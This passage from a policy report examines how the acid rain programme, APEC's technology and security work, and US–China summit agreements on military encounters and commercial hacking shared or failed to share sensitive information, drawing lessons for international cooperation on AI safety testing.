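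The forum went ahead anyway, with Soviet scientists present, but the persecution of their colleagues became one of its subjects. A minister told the House of Lords that Lord Todd, who led the British delegation, had spoken in his opening statement of the "extent and depth of resentment" over Soviet treatment of Sakharov and other dissidents (Hansard, 1980). The American scientific academy, of which Sakharov was a foreign associate, had meanwhile restricted its exchanges with the Soviet Union. *Hamburg forum a success — of a kind* (Dickson, 1980) reports that the academy's council did so after repeated requests from members, although it saw "no long term national benefit" in adjusting scientific exchanges to every political event.

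The forum ended on 3 March with an agreed report. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, thought the firmness of Western participants had made this possible. It described the progress at Hamburg and the other specialised meetings that followed Helsinki as modest.

The same crisis affected the Hamburg forum and EMEP quite differently. On 22 May 1980, less than three months after the forum closed, the Soviet Union became the first country to ratify the air pollution convention. The difference may be partly due to who attended. The eminent scientists at Hamburg had come to speak about science in general, and Sakharov was a fellow scientist. EMEP's meteorologists had a narrower task, and their governments wanted the results. Two cases cannot prove this, but they fit Myrdal's preference for private meetings about practical problems.

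### How the pollution programme does on the three tests

EMEP did well at producing new information. The Soviet Union supplied estimates of the sulphur crossing its border, in an agreed format, and compared its model with a Western one. It did this by withholding the sensitive part of the data, which stayed secret for more than a decade. The need to rely on border estimates ended only with the Cold War.

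It also survived a long run of crises. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the convention's provisional governing body met in 1980 and set up a working group on the effects of sulphur. In 1984, after talks on nuclear missiles in Europe broke down, East and West agreed on permanent funding for EMEP. It took some thirty attempts to find a cost-sharing formula that everyone could accept, and the Eastern countries won the right to pay in kind. But if Björkbom is right about Soviet motives, the quarrel over missiles helped to produce the sulphur protocol, which makes the protocol weaker evidence that technical work can be kept separate from politics. The funding agreement is better evidence because it had little propaganda value for anyone.

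On this evidence, the Commission was only partly responsible for the exchange, but it did much more than host it. Norway and the Soviet Union agreed in their own talks to press for a convention, and experts worked out the data compromise in Oslo. The Commission supplied what the two countries could not easily have created themselves. It already had a standing committee of government environmental advisers, dating from 1972, whose task force designed EMEP. Its staff had long experience of East–West disputes. It was also one of very few bodies in which both blocs sat as equals, whereas the OECD, which had done the earlier research, had no Eastern members. The convention outlived the Cold War, which had shaped it, and now has 51 parties, according to BMU's *The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*.

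The acid rain case offers only limited encouragement for AI, because sulphur dioxide was not a weapon. The Soviet Union wanted to hide its factories, and it could do so while still reporting their pollution. With an advanced AI model, the dangerous ability is often the very thing a government wants to keep secret. If a government reported on its best model's ability to attack computer networks but removed everything of military value, there might be little left in the report. The goods under COCOM's embargo are a closer match for AI than acid rain is, and the Commission achieved nothing on those.

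Outsiders could also measure the pollution. A rain collector in a Norwegian forest caught British and Soviet sulphur whether or not those governments had declared it, which gave every government a reason to keep its figures plausible. Most of what matters about an unreleased AI model stays inside the company that built it, so other countries cannot measure it independently. Foreign laboratories can directly test models that anyone can download, but for the rest, a rival would have to rely on what the other side chose to report.

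## How has APEC handled sensitive technologies in the past?

APEC has dealt with computers, chips, telephone equipment, genetically modified crops and personal data, and its members have nearly always aimed to make it cheaper to move them across borders. Its technology work has mostly started from exporters' complaints, whereas the acid rain talks in Geneva started from a danger that both Cold War blocs wanted to measure.

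APEC describes very different activities as cooperation, which matters when judging its record. A government can remove a trade barrier just by changing what it charges or requires at the border, rules that traders already know, but to share safety information it has to tell others how a product fails, how its own specialists test it or what threat they have found. Removing barriers can create goodwill, but it doesn't help a rival government tell an accident from an attack.

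### Tariffs on computers and chips

In 1996 APEC's trade ministers heard an explanation of the plan to abolish tariffs on information technology through the WTO. They agreed only to consider it further before WTO ministers met in Singapore that December (APEC 1996). APEC's trade committee then held preparatory discussions, according to the ministers' November statement, reproduced by Xinhua.

When the leaders met in the Philippines in November, Malaysia led a group that opposed a strict deadline for ending tariffs. It feared that high-tech firms in poorer countries would go out of business if tariffs disappeared too soon, according to RCR Wireless' *Clinton Gains Support to End Telecom Tariffs by Turn of Century*. Clinton personally lobbied the other leaders for a firm date, but the Americans and others had to make concessions to avoid an embarrassing defeat. The leaders' final text called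 for an agreement that would "substantially eliminate tariffs by the year 2000" but also recognised "the need for flexibility" in the Geneva negotiations (APEC, 1996). An American official admitted at a briefing that consensus in APEC sometimes "takes a little while to fashion" (The White House, 1996).

APEC's vague wording did little harm because a binding negotiation followed within three weeks, as Washington had planned. The Los Angeles Times' *APEC Nations Endorse Cuts in Tariffs by 2000* reports that the United States pushed hard for the APEC text and hoped to get similar language from the much larger WTO. In December, 29 participants concluded the Information Technology Agreement. The proposal did not originate in APEC, but the summit gave Washington a public promise from Malaysia and other doubters just before the binding decision.

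China endorsed APEC's 1996 call for the Information Technology Agreement five years before it entered the WTO, and it joined the agreement in 2003. The agreement covers semiconductors and many of the machines that make them, which are now the main targets of American export controls. The agreement and the controls are compatible because the agreement removes tariffs on these goods but does not oblige anyone to sell them.

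### The Beijing breakthrough of 2014

By 2012 the product list was badly out of date, and governments began talks in Geneva to extend it. The talks broke down in late 2013 because the participants could not agree on which products to cover, and China wanted to leave many out. The United States and China settled their differences a year later in Beijing, while China was hosting APEC. JD Supra, a legal news site, said the deal removed a major roadblock.

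Michael Froman, the US trade representative, announced a US–China deal to expand free trade in tech products on 10 November 2014, just after Barack Obama had told the other APEC leaders about it. Negotiators had reached the deal the night before, according to USTR's *Ambassador Froman Announces Major Breakthrough on Negotiations to Eliminate Tariffs* (2014). Fortune's *U.S., China reach deal to expand free trade in tech products* (2014) called it good news for the two countries' economic relationship and listed game consoles, satellite navigation devices and wireless headsets among the goods that would become cheaper. Obama also told the leaders that APEC's work had led to the original agreement, according to China Daily's *President Xi to visit US in September* (2015). The same week, the two governments announced agreements on military notification and encounters.

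The White House's *Supporting Economic Growth at Home and Abroad by Eliminating Trade Barriers* describes the deal as an understanding between the United States and China that would allow the WTO talks to resume. Agence Europe's *Breakthrough on review of WTO agreement on ITC* (2014) reports that it was announced on the sidelines of the summit and that 54 countries were involved in the wider talks. Those countries still had to agree on a list of products, and a round in Geneva in December 2014 failed, mainly because South Korea wanted to include products that China resisted. Negotiators settled the list in July 2015, and more than fifty WTO members concluded the wider agreement in Nairobi that December. It covered 201 products, including newer chips, chipmaking machines and medical scanners, and the WTO estimated trade in them at more than $1.3 trillion a year.

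Of the APEC cases, this one best supports the argument that summits work as deadlines. The talks had been stuck for a year, and the two sides settled their differences on the eve of the leaders' session. Froman's account suggests they bargained to the end, although a trade minister announcing a success has reason to dramatize it. The host also had a strong interest in a visible result at its own summit. But neither side had to disclose how its chips worked or what they could do. Negotiators went through a list of customs codes and marked which tariffs would fall to zero.

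### Accepting each other's laboratories

The arrangement on telecoms equipment comes closer to sharing safety information. Regulators require telephones and routers to pass tests before they can be sold, so that they don't injure users, jam other radio equipment or damage the network. A manufacturer that sells in ten countries may have to repeat much the same tests ten times. APEC's telecommunications ministers adopted a mutual recognition arrangement in 1998 to reduce this duplication.

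Under the arrangement, the exporting economy names laboratories that it considers competent, and the importing economy's regulator checks and recognises them. In the first phase, the regulator accepts test reports from those laboratories but still decides whether to approve the product. In the second, it also accepts the exporting economy's certificate of approval. Participation is voluntary, and each pair of economies activates the arrangement by exchanging letters. A further arrangement in 2010 allowed economies to recognise one another's technical requirements as equivalent, so that a product tested against one set would not need testing against the other.

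The United States uses the arrangement with Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, among others. Taiwan takes part under its APEC name, which has avoided a dispute with its partners over its status. China has no such arrangement with the United States, but Chinese laboratories still tested equipment for the American market because private accreditation bodies had approved them. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics sold in the United States. It then voted to stop recognising laboratories controlled by governments that the US government regards as adversaries.

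APEC's method is more useful for AI than its record. In principle, two governments could recognise each other's testing bodies without seeing a product's design, starting with test reports and adding certificates later. But the method worked among economies that already trusted each other's laboratories, and on tests with public procedures. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would lose much of its value if its contents were public, and a regulator could hardly accept a result without knowing how the laboratory got it.

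### Green goods and modified crops

In 2011, when the United States hosted APEC, its leaders promised to cut tariffs on environmental goods to 5 per cent or less by the end of 2015. The following year in Vladivostok, they agreed on a list of 54 such goods, including solar panels, wind turbines, equipment for measuring pollution and bamboo flooring. A specific target and deadline were unusual for a voluntary forum, and most members carried out the cuts.

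In July 2014, the United States, China, the European Union and eleven other WTO members opened talks in Geneva on a binding agreement, using the APEC list as their starting point. They hoped to follow the path of the Information Technology Agreement, but the talks collapsed in December 2016. European officials complained that China had produced a new list very late. China replied that it had been flexible and that others had ignored its main concerns. One dispute was over bicycles. China wanted zero tariffs on them, but the European Union did not, having protected its own makers against Chinese competition for two decades.

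APEC's promise to cap tariffs at 5 per cent did not cover the most heated dispute, which was over Chinese solar cells. In October 2012, a month after the Vladivostok summit, the US Commerce Department decided on duties against cells it judged to be unfairly cheap or subsidised. These duties come on top of ordinary tariffs, so Washington could keep its APEC promise and still tax Chinese panels heavily. The whole episode concerned prices, and governments shared almost no information about the safety of the goods.

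APEC's policy dialogue on agricultural biotechnology deals with a subject much closer to AI. It began in 2002, with strong American support, so that officials could compare how they assess the risks of genetically modified crops. Regulators face some of the same problems with these crops as with AI models: the developer holds most of the data, governments disagree about how much proof of safety to require, and a product approved in one country can turn up in one that has not approved it. American farm exporters had a commercial interest in faster approvals. The dialogue has produced no binding commitments.

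A dispute of this type arose in November 2013, when China began rejecting American maize containing a trait developed by the Swiss company Syngenta. American farmers could grow it legally, but China had not yet approved it for import. China rejected more than a million tonnes over the following months. It approved the trait in December 2014, and the American agriculture secretary announced the approval at a meeting of the two countries' trade commission. Eleven years of regional dialogue had probably helped some officials understand each other's systems, but it had not aligned their approval dates, and the two governments settled the matter bilaterally.

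### The privacy rules that left APEC

APEC's clearest failure to keep a project inside the forum involved personal data. In November 2004, ministers, including China's, endorsed the APEC Privacy Framework, a set of principles for protecting personal information without blocking its movement between economies (APEC, 2004). Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which followed in 2011, a company submits its privacy practices to an approved certifier. If it passes, it can show customers and regulators in participating economies that it meets a common standard, and a privacy regulator in its home economy can act if it breaks its privacy commitments.

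China endorsed the principles but never joined the certification system, probably for legal as well as political reasons. The system is meant to let data move freely, while China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical systems to keep important data in the country unless they pass a government review. By 2022, only nine of APEC's members were taking part and only 44 organisations held a certificate, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

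On 21 April 2022, seven of the nine (the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan) announced a separate body, the Global CBPR Forum. The forum's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration* (2022) argued that trusted data flows had become essential to companies of every size. *Global Data Transfer Developments* (2022), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the practical reason for leaving as admitting economies from outside APEC's 21. The new system runs independently of APEC's, according to Hunton's *APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules Go Global*.

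Critics suspected other motives. Japan's Nikkei reported that the move aimed to exclude China and Russia. Global Times said it looked more like an American attempt to turn a little-used scheme into the world's main rule for data transfers. The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *Global CBPRs*, pointed out that nobody had explained the absence of Mexico and Australia, and he saw few differences from the old rules.

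The founders' stated reason for leaving, to admit members from outside APEC, holds up fairly well. Australia joined within months, Britain became an associate in 2023, and the new body began issuing its own certificates in June 2025. But this does not explain why they left rather than opening APEC's scheme to outsiders. APEC's rules would have required all 21 members to agree to that, and the founders announced the new body eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. China lost no seat, since it had stayed out of the scheme for eleven years, but the departure ended any chance for Beijing or Moscow to block changes. The rules and the timing suggest that the founders wanted to avoid such a veto, though this is an inference and is compatible with a sincere wish to expand.

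Any AI project that begins in APEC faces the same risk. Members who find the consensus rule too slow can take the text elsewhere, and those that already trust one another are the most likely to leave together. In this case, Taiwan was able to go with them under its APEC name, while China had never been part of the scheme.

### Security work after September 2001

APEC's security programme began in Shanghai in October 2001, when leaders met five weeks after the attacks on the United States and promised to cooperate on terrorist finance, customs, air and sea transport and energy supply. A year later they launched the Secure Trade in the APEC Region (STAR) initiative, and in February 2003 senior officials created a counter-terrorism task force. APEC (2006), a history of the task force overseen by its Philippine chairman, openly describes what did not work.

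Officials justified the programme in economic terms. The review cites an estimate that the attacks cost the United States about $660 billion over four years. On that basis, members could agree to screen baggage, inspect containers and protect ports, provided that the measures did not slow trade. Most of the standards came from specialised bodies such as the International Maritime Organization and the World Customs Organization. APEC mainly pressed its members to adopt these standards and paid for training.

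APEC members did share some information. In September 2005 the United States and its close ally Australia began a trial that let each check the other's records of lost and stolen passports in real time, and New Zealand, another close ally, later joined. Other members agreed to send their passport data to Interpol, the international police organisation. China started doing so in August 2016, eleven years after APEC's commitment, and had supplied records of more than four million documents by the time of its 2020 report to APEC.

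APEC members found it much harder to work together on matters closer to war. According to the review, governments mostly dealt with weapons of mass destruction and export controls individually, for several reasons. Most task force members were diplomats or trade officials who needed technical questions explained to them. Some developing economies did not see radioactive material as their problem, and some members thought that bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency were better placed to act. Members also repeatedly insisted that APEC was not a security organisation.

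APEC has used "consensus" in more than one sense. In some of its work, all 21 economies must agree on the substance and the timetable. In other work, members agree on a goal and reach it at their own pace, or a willing group goes first in what APEC calls a "pathfinder". The task force leaned towards requiring full agreement. A working group on AI risk would probably do the same, because members are strictest about consensus where they see security at stake.

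APEC's telecommunications group exchanged experience on cybersecurity, advised members on cybercrime laws and helped them set up computer emergency response teams, which handle attacks on networks. China pursued its most relevant proposal, an initiative on sharing information about emergency responses to computer security incidents, through the ASEAN Regional Forum rather than APEC. China's report, published by APEC (2020), describes the initiative and a workshop on it run jointly with Singapore and Cambodia. The report also lists cyber dialogues already held with five APEC members, including Russia, Japan and Australia. It mentions the United States only among the governments with which China planned to pursue such dialogues.

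### Export controls in a trade forum

In Bangkok in 2003, APEC's leaders promised to adopt and enforce effective export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In November 2004, ministers in Santiago agreed on a paper called "Key Elements for Effective Export Control Systems", which APEC (2004) lists among the year's policy documents. An export control system generally needs a law, a list of controlled goods, officials who decide on licences, and customs officers who can stop a shipment.

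American officials presented the result as a commitment to tighten controls (USINFO, 2004), but Malaysia's trade minister, Rafidah Aziz, accused some developed economies of pushing APEC beyond its economic mandate (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2004). In its own review two years later, APEC listed the key elements of a good export control system among its achievements but admitted that initiatives on effective export controls had not won full consensus.

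Chinese ministers attended the Santiago meeting, and Chinese officials worked in the task force and helped with its review. China was also building up its own export controls. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, and for the first time publicly announced fines on companies that had broken its missile export rules. The United States was not satisfied and imposed sanctions on Chinese firms in April, September, November and December of that year, mostly over suspected sales to Iran.

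The detailed exchange between the two countries took place outside APEC. Between October and December 2004, four Chinese officials from the commerce and defence ministries and the customs service spent two months in the United States on a US government training programme about export controls, held at the center that published this account. They met officials from four US departments and congressional staff. The programme continued while Washington was sanctioning Chinese companies, and its organisers expected to hold another the next summer. Also in October 2004, officials from eight economies, including China and the United States, agreed on export control principles in Tokyo.

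That is a modest example of technical contact continuing during a dispute, but the contact was easier to maintain because both governments wanted to keep nuclear and missile technology from third parties, and the United States was asking China to help enforce the rules. Today's American limits on advanced chips target China itself, so its officials have far less reason to attend a course on how to apply them.

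APEC did little further work on the subject. Carnegie Endowment (2012) still only suggested that APEC could teach companies about the risk of proliferation. In October 2013 APEC held a two-day workshop in Kuala Lumpur on "strategic trade management", a milder term for export controls. The Malaysian official who opened it said there was "considerable unevenness" among members' systems (APEC, 2013). Malaysia had passed its own control law in 2010, six years after its minister had objected to the topic. The same month as the workshop, APEC's ministers renewed a promise to avoid "imposing new export restrictions" (APEC, 2013). Governments could therefore cite APEC in support of either making controls work or not adding to them.

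The counter-terrorism group's *CTWG Work Plan for 2020* still included a report on promoting strategic trade management. APEC members also file action plans, which APEC describes as checklists of what each has done. In its 2020 plan, China reported steady progress on a national export control law, which it passed that October. It also said it exports shoulder-fired missiles only to sovereign states and requires a certificate naming the final user. But under export controls, it entered "N/A" for APEC training received, help needed and help offered. No other member checks these plans, so they show little more than what a government is willing to state publicly.

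### The small share that was safety information

In this area, APEC has mostly removed barriers. The tariff agreements and the environmental goods list did only that, and the privacy rules protected people's data mainly so that companies could keep moving it. The telecoms arrangement involved real test results, but it has never operated between the United States and China.

APEC's closest approach to shared safety work was often routine and drew little attention. At the 2004 meeting, ministers encouraged training in the United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemical hazards, so that a worker in one economy could understand a warning written in another. They noted a Chinese food safety initiative that would spread a standard method for finding where food can become contaminated. APEC's life sciences forum also began taking part in the international body that aligns the rules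 for testing medicines. In each case specialists used common definitions of danger, as AI safety officials would need to, but other organisations had written them.

APEC was better at persuading governments to use a shared standard than at producing one, and it had little success in getting rivals to exchange private information. The review's year-by-year list of achievements from 2002 to 2006 includes no direct exchange of security information between China and the United States, although their officials met regularly. In August 2014, Beijing hosted the ninth STAR conference, on transport security, with more than a hundred participants, according to APEC. Specialists can meet each other at conferences of that size, but few governments would disclose a weakness in front of so many people.

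In 2006, APEC expanded its register of experts in pandemics and disasters to include contact points for aviation and for restarting business after an emergency. The register let officials in a crisis find the right counterpart abroad without going through a foreign ministry. This small project resembles the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on twenty years later. Such a list costs little, and members could accept it easily because it dealt with typhoons, disease and terrorists. It was not designed for emergencies in which one member might suspect another of being the cause.

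## What had US and Chinese leaders agreed on the sidelines of economic summits before AI?

Starting with the first APEC leaders' meeting, American and Chinese presidents privately discussed subjects that APEC's committees avoided. Their early talks were mostly about repairing relations after a rupture. By the mid-2010s they were also announcing written agreements on military encounters and computer hacking, which came closer to technical confidence-building.

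### Three meetings after a rupture

Clinton and Jiang Zemin met for about ninety minutes at the APEC summit that Clinton hosted in Seattle in November 1993. It was the first meeting between American and Chinese presidents since the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. Neither moved much on human rights, missile sales or trade. The United States had imposed sanctions that August over Chinese missile technology for Pakistan, but just before the meeting it said it would let China buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. At the summit, Clinton could meet Jiang without offering him a state visit, which many in Congress would have opposed.

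When Clinton and Jiang met beside the APEC summit in Auckland in September 1999, they agreed to restart talks on China's entry to the WTO. The talks had stopped after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, during NATO's war over Kosovo, and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a targeting error, which many people in China did not believe, and Beijing also broke off military contacts. Officials reached a WTO deal on 15 November. Both governments already wanted the deal and had come close to it in April, so the meeting probably brought it forward rather than made it possible. Senior defence talks resumed only in January 2000.

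The next rupture came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days after their emergency landing. George W. Bush first met Jiang that October at the APEC summit in Shanghai, but because of the September attacks they talked mainly about terrorism. Officers from the two countries had discussed the collision on Guam in September under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for regular talks on safety at sea. Neither meeting produced rules for encounters between military aircraft, and the two countries did not agree on any for another fourteen years.

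### The military memoranda of 2014

The 1998 consultations had achieved little by 2014, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington think-tank project. The new effort began in June 2013, when Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and Xi suggested that their militaries explore confidence-building measures. In *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, Dutton and Erickson (2015), then professors at the US Naval War College, trace the 2014 memoranda to that suggestion.

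On 19 August 2014, a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft east of Hainan, rolled over it and passed within 45 feet. According to Dutton's *MOUs* (2015), the incident made Washington want results before the APEC summit in Beijing that November. Two working groups, with officers from both countries, negotiated for eight weeks and held five week-long meetings. The defence departments signed the rules for air and sea encounters on 10 November, and the presidents announced them two days later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior (Supplement)* (2015). By then the APEC leaders' meeting had ended, and Obama was finishing a state visit to China. At the press conference, Xi only endorsed a document that the two defence departments had signed (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2014).

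In the rules memorandum, the two sides agreed only to follow conventions that both had already accepted, including the international regulations for avoiding collisions at sea and a code for unplanned encounters that Pacific navies had adopted earlier that year. American crews did not have to change their practices. Washington benefited because China's military publicly accepted the same standards, and China's neighbours could then hold it to them too. Officers can raise alleged breaches in the consultations established in 1998, but neither arrangement includes a means of enforcement.

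The memorandum also did not address the cause of most dangerous encounters. China considers foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast illegal without its consent, while the United States considers those waters and the airspace above them open and keeps flying there. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, welcomed the agreement as the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had concluded, but thought much work remained (Zhou, 2015).

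A second memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), is entirely voluntary. Despite its title, it does not require either side to announce an exercise in advance, which the Helsinki Final Act had provided for. Each defence department may brief the other on white papers, speeches and changes of strategy, and may invite the other's officers to watch an exercise, in writing and at least eight weeks ahead. Neither may pass on what it learns without the other's permission, and either can withdraw by written notice. Colonels from both sides are supposed to meet every year, compare lists of the notifications exchanged and report to a higher-level meeting, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks.

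The Americans had also wanted each side to warn the other before launching ballistic missiles. China had agreed to do that with Russia in 2009 but was wary of a similar arrangement with the United States, according to *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison, 2014). An agreement was still an American priority a year after that visit. China did tell Washington in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, but without any such agreement.

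The summit gave negotiators a useful deadline, but they ran out of time to write the rules for aircraft, so a memorandum on "air and maritime encounters" at first covered only ships. Aircraft were the greater danger, as the collision of 2001 and the near miss in August had shown. The two sides promised to add rules for aircraft in 2015, but Lawrence and her colleagues warned that disputes over American reconnaissance flights could derail the plan.

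The US and Chinese defence departments signed the air rules on 15 and 18 September 2015, in time for Xi's state visit to Washington a week later. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) lists the rules together with a new annex on crisis communications. So the same officials met two deadlines in under a year, one set by an APEC summit and the other by a bilateral visit, which suggests that the date of a leaders' meeting mattered more than the forum.

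### How the military rules fared

That same month, the crew of an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft reported an "unsafe" interception by Chinese fighters, although the Pentagon saw no sign of a near collision, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015). An analysis published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credited the memorandum with reviving the 1998 consultations but noted that the two air forces had no plans to practise the new procedures together. In 2018 the defence ministers of ASEAN and eight partners, including the United States and China, took up similar guidelines for military aircraft, according to Bloomberg's *U.S., China Agree to Asia Defense Rules to Avoid Air Crashes*. The rules therefore spread through a meeting of defence ministers, without APEC's involvement.

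Later crises tested the two memoranda more severely. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the maritime consultations, the meetings at which officers were supposed to review the memoranda. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had agreed on procedures for crisis communications more than seven years earlier. By October 2023 the Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky interceptions of American aircraft in two years, which it said was more than in the previous decade. China blames the American flights for these encounters.

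The memoranda remained in force throughout, but the meetings that gave them any effect stopped. Military contact is one of the first things Beijing suspends in a dispute, as it had shown in 1999, and the negotiators had made the yearly reviews part of that contact. The talks resumed after Biden and Xi met beside the APEC summit in California in November 2023, so a forum's schedule helped restore the talks, as it had helped create them. Outsiders cannot tell how much new information the two militaries gave each other when relations were good, because the notifications are confidential.

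### The promise on commercial hacking

Obama and Xi announced their best-known promise on technology at the White House on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit, not at an economic summit. The G20 took it up afterwards.

American officials had for years accused Chinese state hackers of stealing industrial secrets on a huge scale. Washington accepted hacking for national security, which it also did, but wanted a ban on stealing secrets to help companies compete. Beijing rejected the distinction as hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies.

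By the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, which would have overshadowed Xi's visit. *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, says Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate a way out. The visit served as a deadline for both sides, and the threat of sanctions gave China a reason to meet it.

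The two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies an advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for complaints about slow or poor responses. Obama remained doubtful and repeated his threat of sanctions in front of Xi. "Are words followed by action?" he asked, according to the Associated Press' *Obama, China’s Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015).

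The EastWest Institute's *The China-U.S. Cyber Spying Deal* reports that experts from both sides met in May 2016 to discuss norms for state behaviour, and that officials agreed on a work plan for the hotline in June. After Trump took office, the two governments folded the talks into a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

### What Antalya and Lima added

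Seven weeks after Xi's visit, the G20 leaders met in Antalya, Turkey. In the next-to-last of the 27 paragraphs in their communiqué (G20, 2015), they affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. Obama told reporters that the United States had drafted the norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The wording is nearly the same as in September. The G20 dropped "knowingly", so a government could no longer excuse its support by saying it hadn't known about the theft, but it also changed each government's statement of what it would not do into a statement of what no country should do.

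Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, argues that it was essential for the US and China to agree before the G20 did. By some estimates China was behind more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a pledge against it would have meant little without China, and Obama was far more likely to persuade China in direct talks than in the G20. Once the two largest powers had agreed, the other members found it easy to follow. China also made similar promises separately to Britain, Canada and Australia.

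APEC's leaders repeated the pledge in Lima in November 2016, in a paragraph on the digital economy. The *2016 Leaders’ Declaration* (2016) replaced the word "country" with "economies", APEC's usual term. It extended the pledge to members outside the G20, such as New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, but did not set up a hotline, talks or a procedure for complaints.

### Counting break-ins

FireEye, an American security company, tried to measure the agreement's effect. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or in China's interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations. The number of networks compromised each month fell from about sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that Beijing appeared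 to be keeping its word.

FireEye was more cautious. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and the company attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. It also noticed a further drop just before Xi travelled to Washington, which Beijing may have arranged to avoid embarrassment during the visit. That drop is the only part of the data that looks like the effect of a leaders' meeting.

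The figures have other weaknesses, which Segal (2016) pointed out in *Cyber Week in Review* the week they were released. The hackers might have become harder to detect or more selective, or their targets might have improved their defences. More fundamentally, the promise was about the purpose of a theft, which cannot be determined from a count of break-ins. An investigator would have to show that the stolen material reached a Chinese company and helped it compete. FireEye itself had watched intruders collect files on navigation software, which both an airline supplier and an air force could use.

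In their 2015 agreement on hacking, Obama and Xi never said where security ended and commerce began. By April 2018, an American think tank could find little evidence of Chinese hacking since 2015 that clearly broke the agreement, because its terms were so open to interpretation (CNAS, 2018). Advanced AI would raise the same problem, since a government that stole a rival's model could say it needed the model for defence.

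### How the promise frayed

In 2018 Americans disagreed about whether China was keeping the agreement. In the spring the US Trade Representative's office concluded that China had broken it, in a report that the Trump administration used to justify tariffs. In July James Lewis, a cyber specialist at a Washington think tank, said that "most people think it's holding" (Mitchell, 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*), but he feared that the trade war would destroy it. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Reuters reported that he told the same audience that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. According to Bloomberg, he dated the erosion in China's compliance to the previous year.

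Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for moving the work, as it had already planned, from noisy army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good and dropped it once Washington imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investment. Burke adds that Xi may have regarded the agreement as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Trump took office.

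One later accusation supports the first explanation. On 20 December 2018, the American secretaries of state and homeland security, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), announced in *Joint Statement* that hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security had been breaking into companies that run other firms' computer systems since "at least 2014", before the agreement and well before the tariffs. This is the American government's own account, and it does not show that the hacking continued at the same rate every year. But a campaign that began that early and was still a concern three years after the agreement does not look like retaliation for a trade war.

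The wider endorsement did not stop the hacking, but it let governments that had taken no part in the Washington talks accuse China of breaking a promise made to them. Pompeo and Nielsen said that China had made the same commitment to G20 and APEC members. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, held China to the promise that all APEC economies had made in Lima, in *Cyber campaign attributed to China*, and did not mention the Obama–Xi agreement. Australia cited the G20 text. European emission tables had similarly let Norway identify Britain as a source of sulphur pollution, but Norway had measurements that Britain had come to accept, while China denied the hacking and no common body existed to examine the evidence. *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations’ prosperity*, a later briefing note for G20 leaders, judged the threat "more significant than ever".

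### Port Moresby, 2018

APEC's leaders met in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, on 17 and 18 November 2018, while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods. Xi attended, but Trump sent his vice-president, Mike Pence. Xi and Pence criticised each other's policies in speeches to business leaders before the main meeting.

Officials failed to agree on the summit's declaration. The Americans wanted it to oppose unfair trade practices and support reforming the WTO, and the Chinese saw this language as aimed at them. Police were reportedly called when Chinese diplomats tried to enter the office of Papua New Guinea's foreign minister to discuss the draft, which Beijing denied. Peter O'Neill, the country's prime minister, closed the summit without a declaration, for the first time in APEC's history, and later issued a statement in his own name as chairman.

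The disputed wording was about trade, APEC's own subject. Two years earlier, the same 21 economies had agreed on a sentence about state hacking, a far more sensitive matter, because Obama and Xi had settled it beforehand. The United States and China had no such agreement in Port Moresby, and neither wanted to give way in front of an audience. Trump was absent, so he and Xi could not settle the matter privately at the summit.

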